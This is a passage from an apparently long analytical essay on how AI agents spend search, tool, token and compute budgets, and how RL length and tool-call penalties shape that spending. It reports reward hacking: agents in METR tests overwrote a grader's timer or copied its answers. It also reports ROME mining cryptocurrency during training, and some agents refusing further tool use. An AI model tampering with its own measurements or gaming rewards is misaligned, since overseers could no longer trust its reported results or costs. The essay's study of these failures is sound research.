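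This is evidence against maximisation only if more searching would have helped, and it apparently would have. The researchers also built BATS, a program around the same model that makes it plan, check each answer it proposes and start again if any allowance remains. With a limit of 100 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro in BATS made 87 per question and got 24.6% of questions right, about twice the basic agent's share. The basic agent used only about a seventh of a free allowance that could have improved its results, whereas an agent that pushed unpriced variables to extreme values would have kept searching.

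The agent may have misjudged how much more searching would help. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck. But Bostrom's agent would have kept checking even after finding an answer. In another test, each time the agent proposed an answer, the researchers told it that it still had searches left and should look further. This improved accuracy for a while, but eventually the agent declined to use its tools, and the researchers ended the run after five refusals in a row.

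The agent was not being thrifty either. BATS cost about $1.10 per question and the basic agent about 10 cents, so each additional correct answer cost roughly $8. A user who valued a correct answer at $5 would have wanted the agent to stop early, but the agent could not work this out because it had no prices.

The test used models from 2025, and newer ones may search for longer. BATS kept searching because the program around the model started new attempts until the allowance ran out. The model itself tended to stop after about 14 searches.

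### Showing the agent what it has left

Liu, Wang and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent, after each tool result, how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

With a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker got 12.8% of questions right at 6.8 cents per question. The basic agent with the same limit got 10.3% right at 5.2 cents, so seeing the balance made the agent spend slightly more and answer more questions correctly. With a limit of 100, the basic agent was about as accurate as the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10, but it cost 9.9 cents per question.

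The tracker gives the agent advice as well as a count of its remaining budget. Its prompt tells the agent to make the best use of the available resources, to send three to five varied queries at a time while more than 70% of the budget remains, to narrow its search as the budget shrinks, and to avoid a tool whose budget is almost used up. Some of the improvement may come from this advice, and testing the counter alone would show how much. Since the prompt never asks the agent to save anything, the test shows that agents can pace themselves but not whether they give any weight to unspent budget.

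The same tracker made a larger difference in coding. Gemini 3 Flash worked on 500 software issues with a limit of 50 total tool calls per issue. Without the tracker, it used 46 calls on average and fixed 36.8% of the issues. With the tracker, it used almost the same number of calls and fixed 55.4%. The limit ended many runs, and an agent that sees it approaching can presumably submit its fix before being cut off. Raising the limit to 70 without the tracker increased the rate to 63.0%. The agent therefore did use a larger allowance when it needed one, though its average rose only to 54 calls.

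### Allowances that agents left unused

Like the PostTrainBench agents, which left free GPU hours unused, agents in *PaperBench* (2025) often didn't use all their time. They had up to 12 hours per attempt to reproduce the results of AI research papers from scratch, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. Several scored under 10%, so much of the work was still unfinished.

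The researchers also tried a version in which the agent couldn't end the task early and was prompted to work piece by piece. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did much better, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. This suggests that the OpenAI models had been giving up too soon.

However, the unused hours may have been worth less than they seem. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped its runs of a version of this test at one hour, on the grounds that PaperBench's agents had improved little after the first hour. If so, o1 and o3-mini probably gained more from working in small pieces than from the extra time. An agent that maximised its score would still have used the remaining hours, since they were free and might have helped a little, but the unused hours are weaker evidence than the unused searches.

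### Whether more reasoning pays

Many models have an effort setting that lets developers control how much the model reasons before and between its actions. Russell's prediction applies only if more computation keeps improving the results, which researchers can test by varying this setting.

More reasoning often did not make older models more accurate. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with and without reasoning, and o4-mini at low and high effort. Accuracy did not improve with more reasoning in 21 of 36 comparisons.

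Newer results are more favourable but vary a lot between models. In *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional tasks, GPT-5.2's score rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. On the financial spreadsheet tasks in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. Each agent tried each task only once, so some of this small gain could be chance.

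Higher effort also costs more on tasks where it can't improve the result. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels, but on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. These tasks can't show whether higher effort helps with harder ones. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found on a larger scale that higher effort spent more on easy tasks. It usually solved more tasks overall, but failed some that lower effort had solved. Those failures may be chance, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) also reports that token use grew with effort, but more expensive runs were not consistently better.

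Running a model at low effort isn't always cheapest, because failed attempts also cost money. In one comparison in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

A cost-aware agent would spend more on a problem only when the extra reasoning was likely to help. But a higher effort setting raises spending on easy and hard tasks alike, and the operator has to choose the setting before knowing how hard the tasks will be.

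### Putting prices on tools

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, February 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see prices. It used 765 tasks that require an agent to call online services. Each task had a budget of 50 units and offered 20 tools, each with a random price between 5 and 50 units per call. An answer that went over budget earned nothing. Some agents received no cost information. Others saw the prices and their spending so far, but no program stopped them from going over budget.

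| Model and information | Average price per call | Average spending | Tasks within budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | 28.2 | 102.1 | 34.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and spending shown | 24.2 | 43.4 | 67.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano, no cost information | 27.8 | 145.8 | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and spending shown | 20.1 | 38.1 | 87.6% | 48.5% |

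A tool picked at random would cost 27.5 units on average, and agents that weren't shown prices paid about that much per call. Agents that were shown prices chose somewhat cheaper tools, but they saved more by making fewer calls. Dividing average spending by average price gives roughly 3.6 calls per task without prices and 1.8 with them for GPT-4.1 mini, and 5.2 and 1.9 for GPT-5 nano.

Both models responded strongly to the figures, as one would expect if they had overspent for lack of this information. This doesn't show that they gave weight to money itself, since going over budget meant failing the task. The earlier test for this was the amount left unspent, but that is a poor measure here because the tools are expensive relative to the budget. After one 28-unit call, an agent has 22 units left, which often isn't enough for another.

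GPT-4.1 mini still broke the budget in about a third of the tasks, and GPT-5 nano in about an eighth. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute this to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. An agent can keep retrying even when it sees its balance falling. This fits the earlier argument that retry loops happen because the agent doesn't lower its estimate of the chance of success, a problem that better price information wouldn't fix.

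### A budget that crosses a threshold

An agent that takes its budget into account should change its choice of tool when a better one becomes affordable. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with actions at fixed prices, in invented units like those of the tool prices above. A keyword search of local documents costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep research agent 260 and a call to a human 520.

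In 115 of the tasks, the local documents lack a fact that the agent needs, and only deep research can find it. Completing a task this way costs about 322 units in total. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202 units, which is too little, and of 370 and 644, which are enough. An agent with good judgment would never buy deep research at the lowest budget and would usually buy it at the other two. GPT-5.4 bought it in none of the 115 tasks at 202 units, in one at 370 and in three at 644.

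GPT-5.4 used no tools in 64% to 79% of the runs. It mostly answered from memory or gave up before the price of deep research could matter, so its apparent extreme thrift is weak evidence about how it trades off 260 units against a correct answer. The result is better evidence that the model doesn't use everything its budget allows.

The opposite kind of task gave a different result. In 72 tasks, ordinary search results already contain the answer, and a local search plus one document costs only 40 units. Wu and colleagues ran three models on these with three budgets and recorded their average spending:

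| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when given a larger budget, although the questions were the same. Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the lowest budget on average. Gemini also bought deep research, which none of these tasks needed, for one task at each of the two lower budgets and for 14 tasks (19.4%) at the highest.

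Of all the experiments here, this experiment comes closest to what the unpriced resource explanation predicts when an operator loosens a limit. But Gemini's spending only roughly doubled between the lowest budget and the highest, which was more than five times as large.

A cost-conscious agent might also spend more when given a larger budget, because the budget suggests how much the answer is worth. Someone who allows 480 units for a question probably values the answer more than someone who allows 90. In the earlier formula for the best running time, the amount worth spending grows with the logarithm of the value of success. Sonnet's and Gemini's spending rises in roughly that way, with a somewhat larger step from 90 to 240 than from 240 to 480, though three budgets are too few to establish the curve's shape. If the agents are inferring value from the budget, that is a fairly reasonable form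 of assumed permission. An experiment could test this by telling every agent the same value for an answer and varying only the budget.

Wu and colleagues ran each task once at each budget, so Gemini might make somewhat more or fewer than 14 purchases on another run. They conclude that the budget has to be part of the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and that putting it in the prompt is not enough.

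### Building the budget into the decision

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe a method that does this. A program around the model keeps a tree of partial attempts at a question. Each point in the tree represents what the agent has learned so far along one line of investigation, and each has a score, V. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The program picks a point in the tree, and the model proposes a next step from there, such as a search.
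2. The same model then acts as a critic and judges how much the step added. The program adds that amount to the score of the previous point. Scoring the change is meant to counter the model's tendency to overrate its own work.
3. If the new score passes a threshold, the model writes an answer. If the step added nothing, the model tries a different direction. Otherwise it continues along the same line.
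4. The program calculates r, the share of the budget that remains. It uses the share of tool calls or the share of tokens, whichever is smaller. It then picks the next point with a probability proportional to V^(1/r).
5. After the first answer, the program also averages each point's score with the scores of the points that follow from it, so that lines leading to good answers become more attractive.
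6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the answer with the highest score. If there is no answer by the time the tool calls or most of the tokens have gone, it makes the model write one from the best partial attempt.

The fourth step is where the budget matters. Suppose three points have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

| Budget remaining | Chance of picking 0.8 | Chance of picking 0.6 | Chance of picking 0.4 |
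|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| 20% | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

Early on, the search spreads over many lines, and near the end it concentrates on the most promising one.

Li and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that makes as many independent attempts as the budget allows and takes a majority vote. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on four sets of questions that take several searches to answer. With five tool calls, the model got an average of 33.8% exactly right using the method and 19.4% using the baseline. With twenty calls, the baseline got 33.4%.

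They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using a limit of ten calls. The baseline scored 26.8%. A tree that picked points at random did worse, at 21.5%, because it spread a small budget over too many lines. Adding the critic's scores raised the result to 30.9%. Adding the exponent 1/r, which adjusts the search to the remaining budget, raised it by about eight more points to 38.8%, with the same model and limit.

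The paper also proves that the method reaches an answer with any desired probability if the budget is large enough, assuming some line of investigation makes steady progress. The proof doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. The budgets it requires are also large. If an answer takes three good steps and the program picks the right point one time in five, the bound is about 66 steps for a 95% chance of an answer, whereas the tests allowed at most 20 tool calls.

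This method uses its budget well, but it keeps searching after it has found an answer, until the budget runs out. An easy question therefore uses as much of the budget as a hard one. To save money on easy questions, the method would need a second rule that stops the search when another step is worth less than it costs.

### Budgets in the prompt and budgets in software

In the priced-tool study, some programs blocked any call that would break the budget. This kept every task within budget, and the agents solved more tasks than when they only saw their spending. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 30.9% to between 44.9% and 63.8%, depending on the program, and GPT-5 nano's rose from 48.5% to between 52.8% and 76.0%. A blocked agent can still try something cheaper, whereas one that goes over budget has already failed the task.

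The best of these programs, designed by Liu, Tian and colleagues, simulates the rest of the agent's plan before allowing a call. To allow for retries, it divides the price of each step by its estimated chance of working. For example, a plan might need one tool that costs 10 units and works half the time, and another that costs 24 units and works 80% of the time. The expected cost is then 20 + 30 = 50 units, which just fits the budget. If the first tool worked only 40% of the time, the expected cost would be 55 units, and at its strict setting the program would reject the call and show the agent the simulated plan.

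The system in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) puts the remaining budget in the prompt, where the agent may ignore it, and uses a separate monitor to halt the agent once it has gone over. In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The agents had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision with the contract, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without it.

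The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9% (42 problems to 37). Ye and Tan note that this drop is not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The contract saved about 2.2 million tokens in total, or $11 at $5 per million. If the drop is real, that is about $2.20 saved for each solution lost, which is worthwhile only if a working solution is worth less than that.

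The hard token limit probably didn't produce much of the saving. Agents under contract used 7% of their 50,000 tokens on average, so most never came near the limit. The lower cap on rounds must have helped, since it prevented some of the longest runs, and the agents made half as many calls to the model. But each call also used only about a fifth as many tokens. Shorter histories may explain part of that, and the budget messages in the prompt may explain the rest. Rerunning the experiment with the same cap on rounds in both conditions would separate these effects.

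The monitor was more clearly useful in another of their experiments, in which three agents researched a topic together. One agent kept running past its budget of 40,000 tokens until the monitor halted it at 56,000. The agent overshot for the same reason as Avilla's market-research agent, and without the monitor it might have continued much longer. The prompt apparently affects how many tokens an ordinary run uses, while the monitor matters most in the rare run when an agent ignores the prompt. Cloud accounts need both a prompt and a monitor for the same reason, although their billing data arrives much later.

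### When the agent can change the meter

A price works only if it covers every resource that matters. The priced-tool study charged for tools but not for the model's tokens. Its best program reduced spending on tools but used about three times as many of the unpriced tokens as the agent that only saw its spending. Liu, Tian and colleagues reported this openly, and the tokens may well have been cheap compared with the tools.

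Small details in how usage is counted can have similar effects. Li and colleagues count only successful tool calls, so a failed call uses tokens but none of the tool budget. This does little harm in their tests, but in a system like the accounting agent's, failed calls in a retry loop would go uncounted. In the Budget Tracker experiments, an agent can send several queries in one call, and Liu, Wang and colleagues count each query separately. If they counted calls instead, an agent could get around the limit by putting more queries in each call.

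An agent may also tamper with the measurement of its performance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. In one task, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program for heavy computation. METR found cheating in 6 of 24 runs, including overwriting the grader's timer and copying the grader's answer. In another task that rewarded speed, the agent cheated in all 21 runs. In METR's example, the agent worked out the answer in advance and stored it so that the script appeared to be very fast.

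These agents were trying to reduce a measured cost, and an operator who adds a price to an agent's objective is asking for the same thing. Suppose the objective is quality minus λm, where m is the meter reading. The agent gains λ for every unit it lowers m, whether or not the real cost falls. Making a program twice as fast may take hours of careful work, while changing the timer takes one line. If the agent changes the timer, the real cost is missing from the objective, just as it was before the operator added a price.

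The same risk applies to a penalty on cost during training if the agent can affect how the training software measures cost. METR's cases involve running time within a test, and none shows an agent falsifying a bill. An operator who wants an agent to respond to cost should use the provider's own token count, which would be much harder to change than a timer in the agent's working folder.

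## How training treats compute that carries no cost

Russell's prediction assumes an explicit optimiser with a written objective, and reinforcement learning fits that description. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone who has the reward formula can check which resources it omits. An agent in a single run may not be optimising anything, because the model picks a likely next action and nothing in the loop searches for the run with the highest score.

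A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one includes no penalty for using tokens or tool calls. The prediction is that models will use more of them as training proceeds, wherever doing so raises the reward. Researchers have documented this best for the length of a model's answers.

### Longer answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and no term for the length of the response.

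Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches. One would expect this if training does not penalize computation and more of it helps.

DeepSeek also raised its cap on answer length during training, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both length and performance jumped. Part of the jump probably came from answers that the old cap would have cut off and that could now finish. But it shows that the cap had been limiting the model's use of tokens, and that the extra tokens were useful.

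The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, uses fewer tokens on simple questions than on hard ones, though DeepSeek admits that the model still sometimes reasons too much about simple ones.

### A penalty that shrinks with length

Answers can also grow for a reason that has nothing to do with better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of the growth to GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

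Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average. Training then maximises the average, over many questions, of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ).

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and t is a token's position in that answer. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives a token divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer, and the clipping discourages large changes in one update. Training with this formula makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely.

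Dividing by |oᵢ| causes the problem. Suppose half the answers in the group are right, so that each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens has a penalty of 0.01 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens has only 0.001. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the short answer ten times as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to shorten answers if it trains only on right ones and lengthen them if it trains only on wrong ones.

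Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces |oᵢ| with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), extra length then doesn't dilute a wrong answer's penalty. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so they all have the same weight.

To test the correction, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems with each formula. Under both, answers got longer as the reward rose, which suggests that some of the added length was useful. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this later growth and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter, without hurting performance.

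It's less clear how much the bias contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues claim only that the growth "may also be attributed" to it. DeepSeek's published formula for GRPO doesn't divide by length, although the training code may have differed from it. Such differences are common. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't divide by length either, and found that the code in all five does.

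*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones under GRPO. This might happen without any bias, because hard questions need long answers and lead to more errors.

The training method can also raise or lower the number of tokens a model uses, even when the reward doesn't depend on it. PPO, for example, penalizes the model at each token for departing from an earlier version of itself. These penalties add up over a long answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* suggests may discourage length.

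### Which growth the prediction covers

Answers may also drift in length when longer ones neither raise nor lower the reward. This gives three possible causes of growth:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Does the extreme-value prediction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning succeeds more often | Cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy | Yes |
| The formula penalises long wrong answers less | Growth slows when the formula changes but the reward doesn't | No |
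| Drift with no benefit | Length changes under an unbiased formula while accuracy doesn't | No |

The biased formula accidentally includes length in the objective and favours longer wrong answers. Drift, by contrast, is the flat case described earlier, in which length doesn't affect the objective.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a case in which training without a length penalty favored neither shorter nor longer answers. A model that had already learned to give correct answers of medium length still gave a mixture of medium and long ones after reinforcement learning, without the long ones taking over. With a length penalty, the model became fast and stayed accurate, so the long answers had been unnecessary.

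*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that, without a length penalty, a model's final answers quickly grew longer while its reasoning hardly grew. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that longer answers raised the score without being better. The prediction covers this growth because it helped with the objective the researchers had written, though not the one they intended.

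### How far the growth goes

Models don't always use more compute when training doesn't penalize it. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when researchers trained a small model to answer questions about images, its answers became much shorter early on and then settled, while accuracy improved. When the researchers then rewarded length directly, the answers became much longer but accuracy barely changed. Longer reasoning apparently didn't help this model, so the prediction gives no reason to expect its answers to grow.

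Even where longer answers help, their length often levels off below the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that answers in one project settled at an average of around 5,000 tokens under a limit of 16,000, and in another at around 9,000 under a limit of 24,000. Some answers to hard questions may still have reached the limit. Answers that reach it usually score zero, so when answers vary in length, training favors an average well below the limit.

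*DLER* (2025) comes closer to the extreme case. Its only penalty for length was that answers beyond a limit received no reward. The model quickly shortened its answers, then gradually lengthened them again "to fully exploit the target token budget". Early in training, the model got no reward on about half the questions, so the limit was very tight, and it's not surprising that the model learned to use nearly all of it.

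These results support a moderate version of Russell's prediction. Training increases the use of free tokens as long as they help, but the increase often stops before the limit. This fits the earlier optimal-spending formula, in which the value of extra time falls quickly, better than the idea that a model uses everything it can get.

### Charging for length

The simplest length penalty gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γL, where L is its length in tokens, and a wrong answer a reward of 0. Suppose a model can answer in 2,000 tokens with a 60% chance of being right, or in 6,000 tokens with an 80% chance. At γ = 0.00002, the average reward is 0.58 for the short answer and 0.70 for the long one, so training favours the long one. At γ = 0.0001, the averages are 0.48 and 0.32, so training favours the short one. The researcher who sets γ decides how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.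 *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simple penalties like this often reduce performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare answers to the same question instead. They introduced a length reward because their model's answers grew a lot during training, which they call overthinking. For each answer, they calculate

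λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ or zero, whichever is lower, so a wrong answer can lose reward for its length but never gain any. If three answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. The training software multiplies this length reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary reward. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME in its long form and 60.8 in its short form. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the length reward alone, because Du and colleagues used several methods to shorten the model's answers.

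Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget in the prompt and train the model to follow it. Each training question ends with an instruction to think for n tokens, where n is a random number between 100 and 4,000. One version, L1-Exact, receives

1[correct] − α|n − L|, with α = 0.0003,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Further training with a different reward produces L1-Max:

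1[correct] · clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1).

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and the same α in both formulas, a correct answer earns:

| Tokens used | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0 |

L1-Exact's reward penalizes unused tokens as much as extra ones, so the model learns to use all the tokens it is given, even on an easy question. L1-Max gets a higher reward for finishing early and learns to use fewer tokens than it is allowed when the task doesn't need them all.

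On mathematics, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was about 3% off the requested length, though individual answers varied more. On other subjects, the average was 20% to 40% off. L1-Exact's accuracy was about one percentage point lower than that of the same model trained without length control, while L1-Max matched that model's accuracy. L1-Max also often beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. For both, each doubling of the number of tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

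Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 with a method that cuts the model off at the token limit, or makes it continue if it finishes early. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, because it can fit its reasoning to a small budget, while a cut-off often interrupts the reasoning partway. At least one company has since used L1's rewards to train its own model, with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

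A strong penalty on length can reduce accuracy, although these results may make such penalties look almost harmless. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tried three strengths of penalty. The stronger ones shortened answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. At first, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so there was waste to remove, but this advantage faded as training continued. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), the penalty could come to dominate the reward, after which accuracy drifted downward.

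The timing of the penalty also matters. Du and colleagues first trained without it because it slowed early training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* found that a penalty that worked on a well-trained model made training fail on an earlier version, which hadn't yet learned to give correct answers of medium length.

### Charging for tool calls

Tool calls are closer than answer length to the spending in the incidents. *ATLAS* (2026) calls work on training agents with costs "nascent", and most of it charges for the number of calls instead of dollars. (BAGEN trained models to forecast their consumption, which is a different skill from reducing it.)

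A flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ for every call, whether or not the agent succeeds. This is the earlier rule for retries with λ as the price, so in principle it teaches the behavior an operator would want. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, objects that the penalty is just as strong for languages where the model needs the tool. A useful call can still gain more reward than the penalty removes, but if the model hasn't yet learned to use the tool well, its calls are penalized and rarely help. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties can teach agents to avoid tools altogether.

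*Translate-R1* therefore tests a penalty for tool calls that applies only once the model answers a question correctly often enough without the tool. This avoids penalizing the model for translations it still needs, but it makes the penalty depend on the model's unaided performance as well as the cost of a call.

*CARE-PO* (2026) multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor that falls as the agent makes more calls. The factor depends on how the number of calls compares with an estimate, fixed before training, of how many the task needs. One call is a third of the estimate on a three-call task and a tenth on a ten-call task. Multiplying ensures that every successful run scores higher than every failed one. If each call instead subtracted 0.1 from the score, a success after 12 calls would score −0.2, worse than giving up immediately.

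This guarantee suits an operator who always wants the job finished. But success sometimes costs more than it's worth, and then the agent should give up immediately. The Codex session that spent $453 to avoid a six-day wait may have been such a case. An agent trained with this reward would learn to finish jobs cheaply, but it wouldn't learn that some jobs aren't worth finishing.

A reward can also unintentionally encourage extra calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scored an agent partly on how many of a reference solution's steps it covered, so extra calls raised its chance of a match. The researchers added a penalty for calls beyond a budget, which was six calls for a task that needed four. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three tests by about nine points.

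Operators can also add a charge without retraining the model. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a program divides tasks among agents of different sizes. As a simulated charge for the time that tool calls take rose, the largest agent's share of the tasks fell from 23% to 11%.

### Failures that cost nothing

Several of these penalties apply only to successful attempts. The simple length penalty and L1-Max both give every wrong answer a reward of zero, whatever its length. *CARE-PO*'s reward has the same gap if a failed run has no value. Training this way rewards a model for answering easy questions briefly, but doesn't directly reward it for giving up early on a hopeless one. Yet the largest bills in the incidents seem to have come from agents that continued without making progress.

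GRPO adds to the problem because the model learns nothing from a question, including how long to keep trying, if every attempt in the group fails and earns zero. Each reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Training on success alone therefore neither encourages endless attempts at impossible tasks nor teaches agents to stop. They have to learn to stop from something else, such as tasks they can sometimes solve.

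When all the answers to a question are wrong, Du and colleagues' formula still gives the longest ones the lowest scores, so training favours the shorter ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It gives any answer that exceeds the maximum length a reward of −1, which is worse than the reward for an ordinary wrong answer, because in preliminary tests about 10% of the model's answers were abnormally long and repetitive. A similar penalty for agents could apply to runs that reach a limit on calls without finishing. Reporting that a task is impossible would have to score higher than such a run, but lower than success so that the agent doesn't learn to report it too readily.

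These studies train research models, mostly on mathematics, question answering and simulated tool use. None of them tracks how a deployed agent's tool calls, running time or cloud spending change as training continues without a penalty for them. ROME mined cryptocurrency during agent training, but mining probably wouldn't have raised its reward. Answer length is also an imperfect guide to cloud spending, because an agent that never rents a server in training can't learn from the reward whether renting one helps. Companies that train agents could look for the effect in their own records by plotting calls per task against training steps, separating tasks the agent eventually solves from those it never solves.
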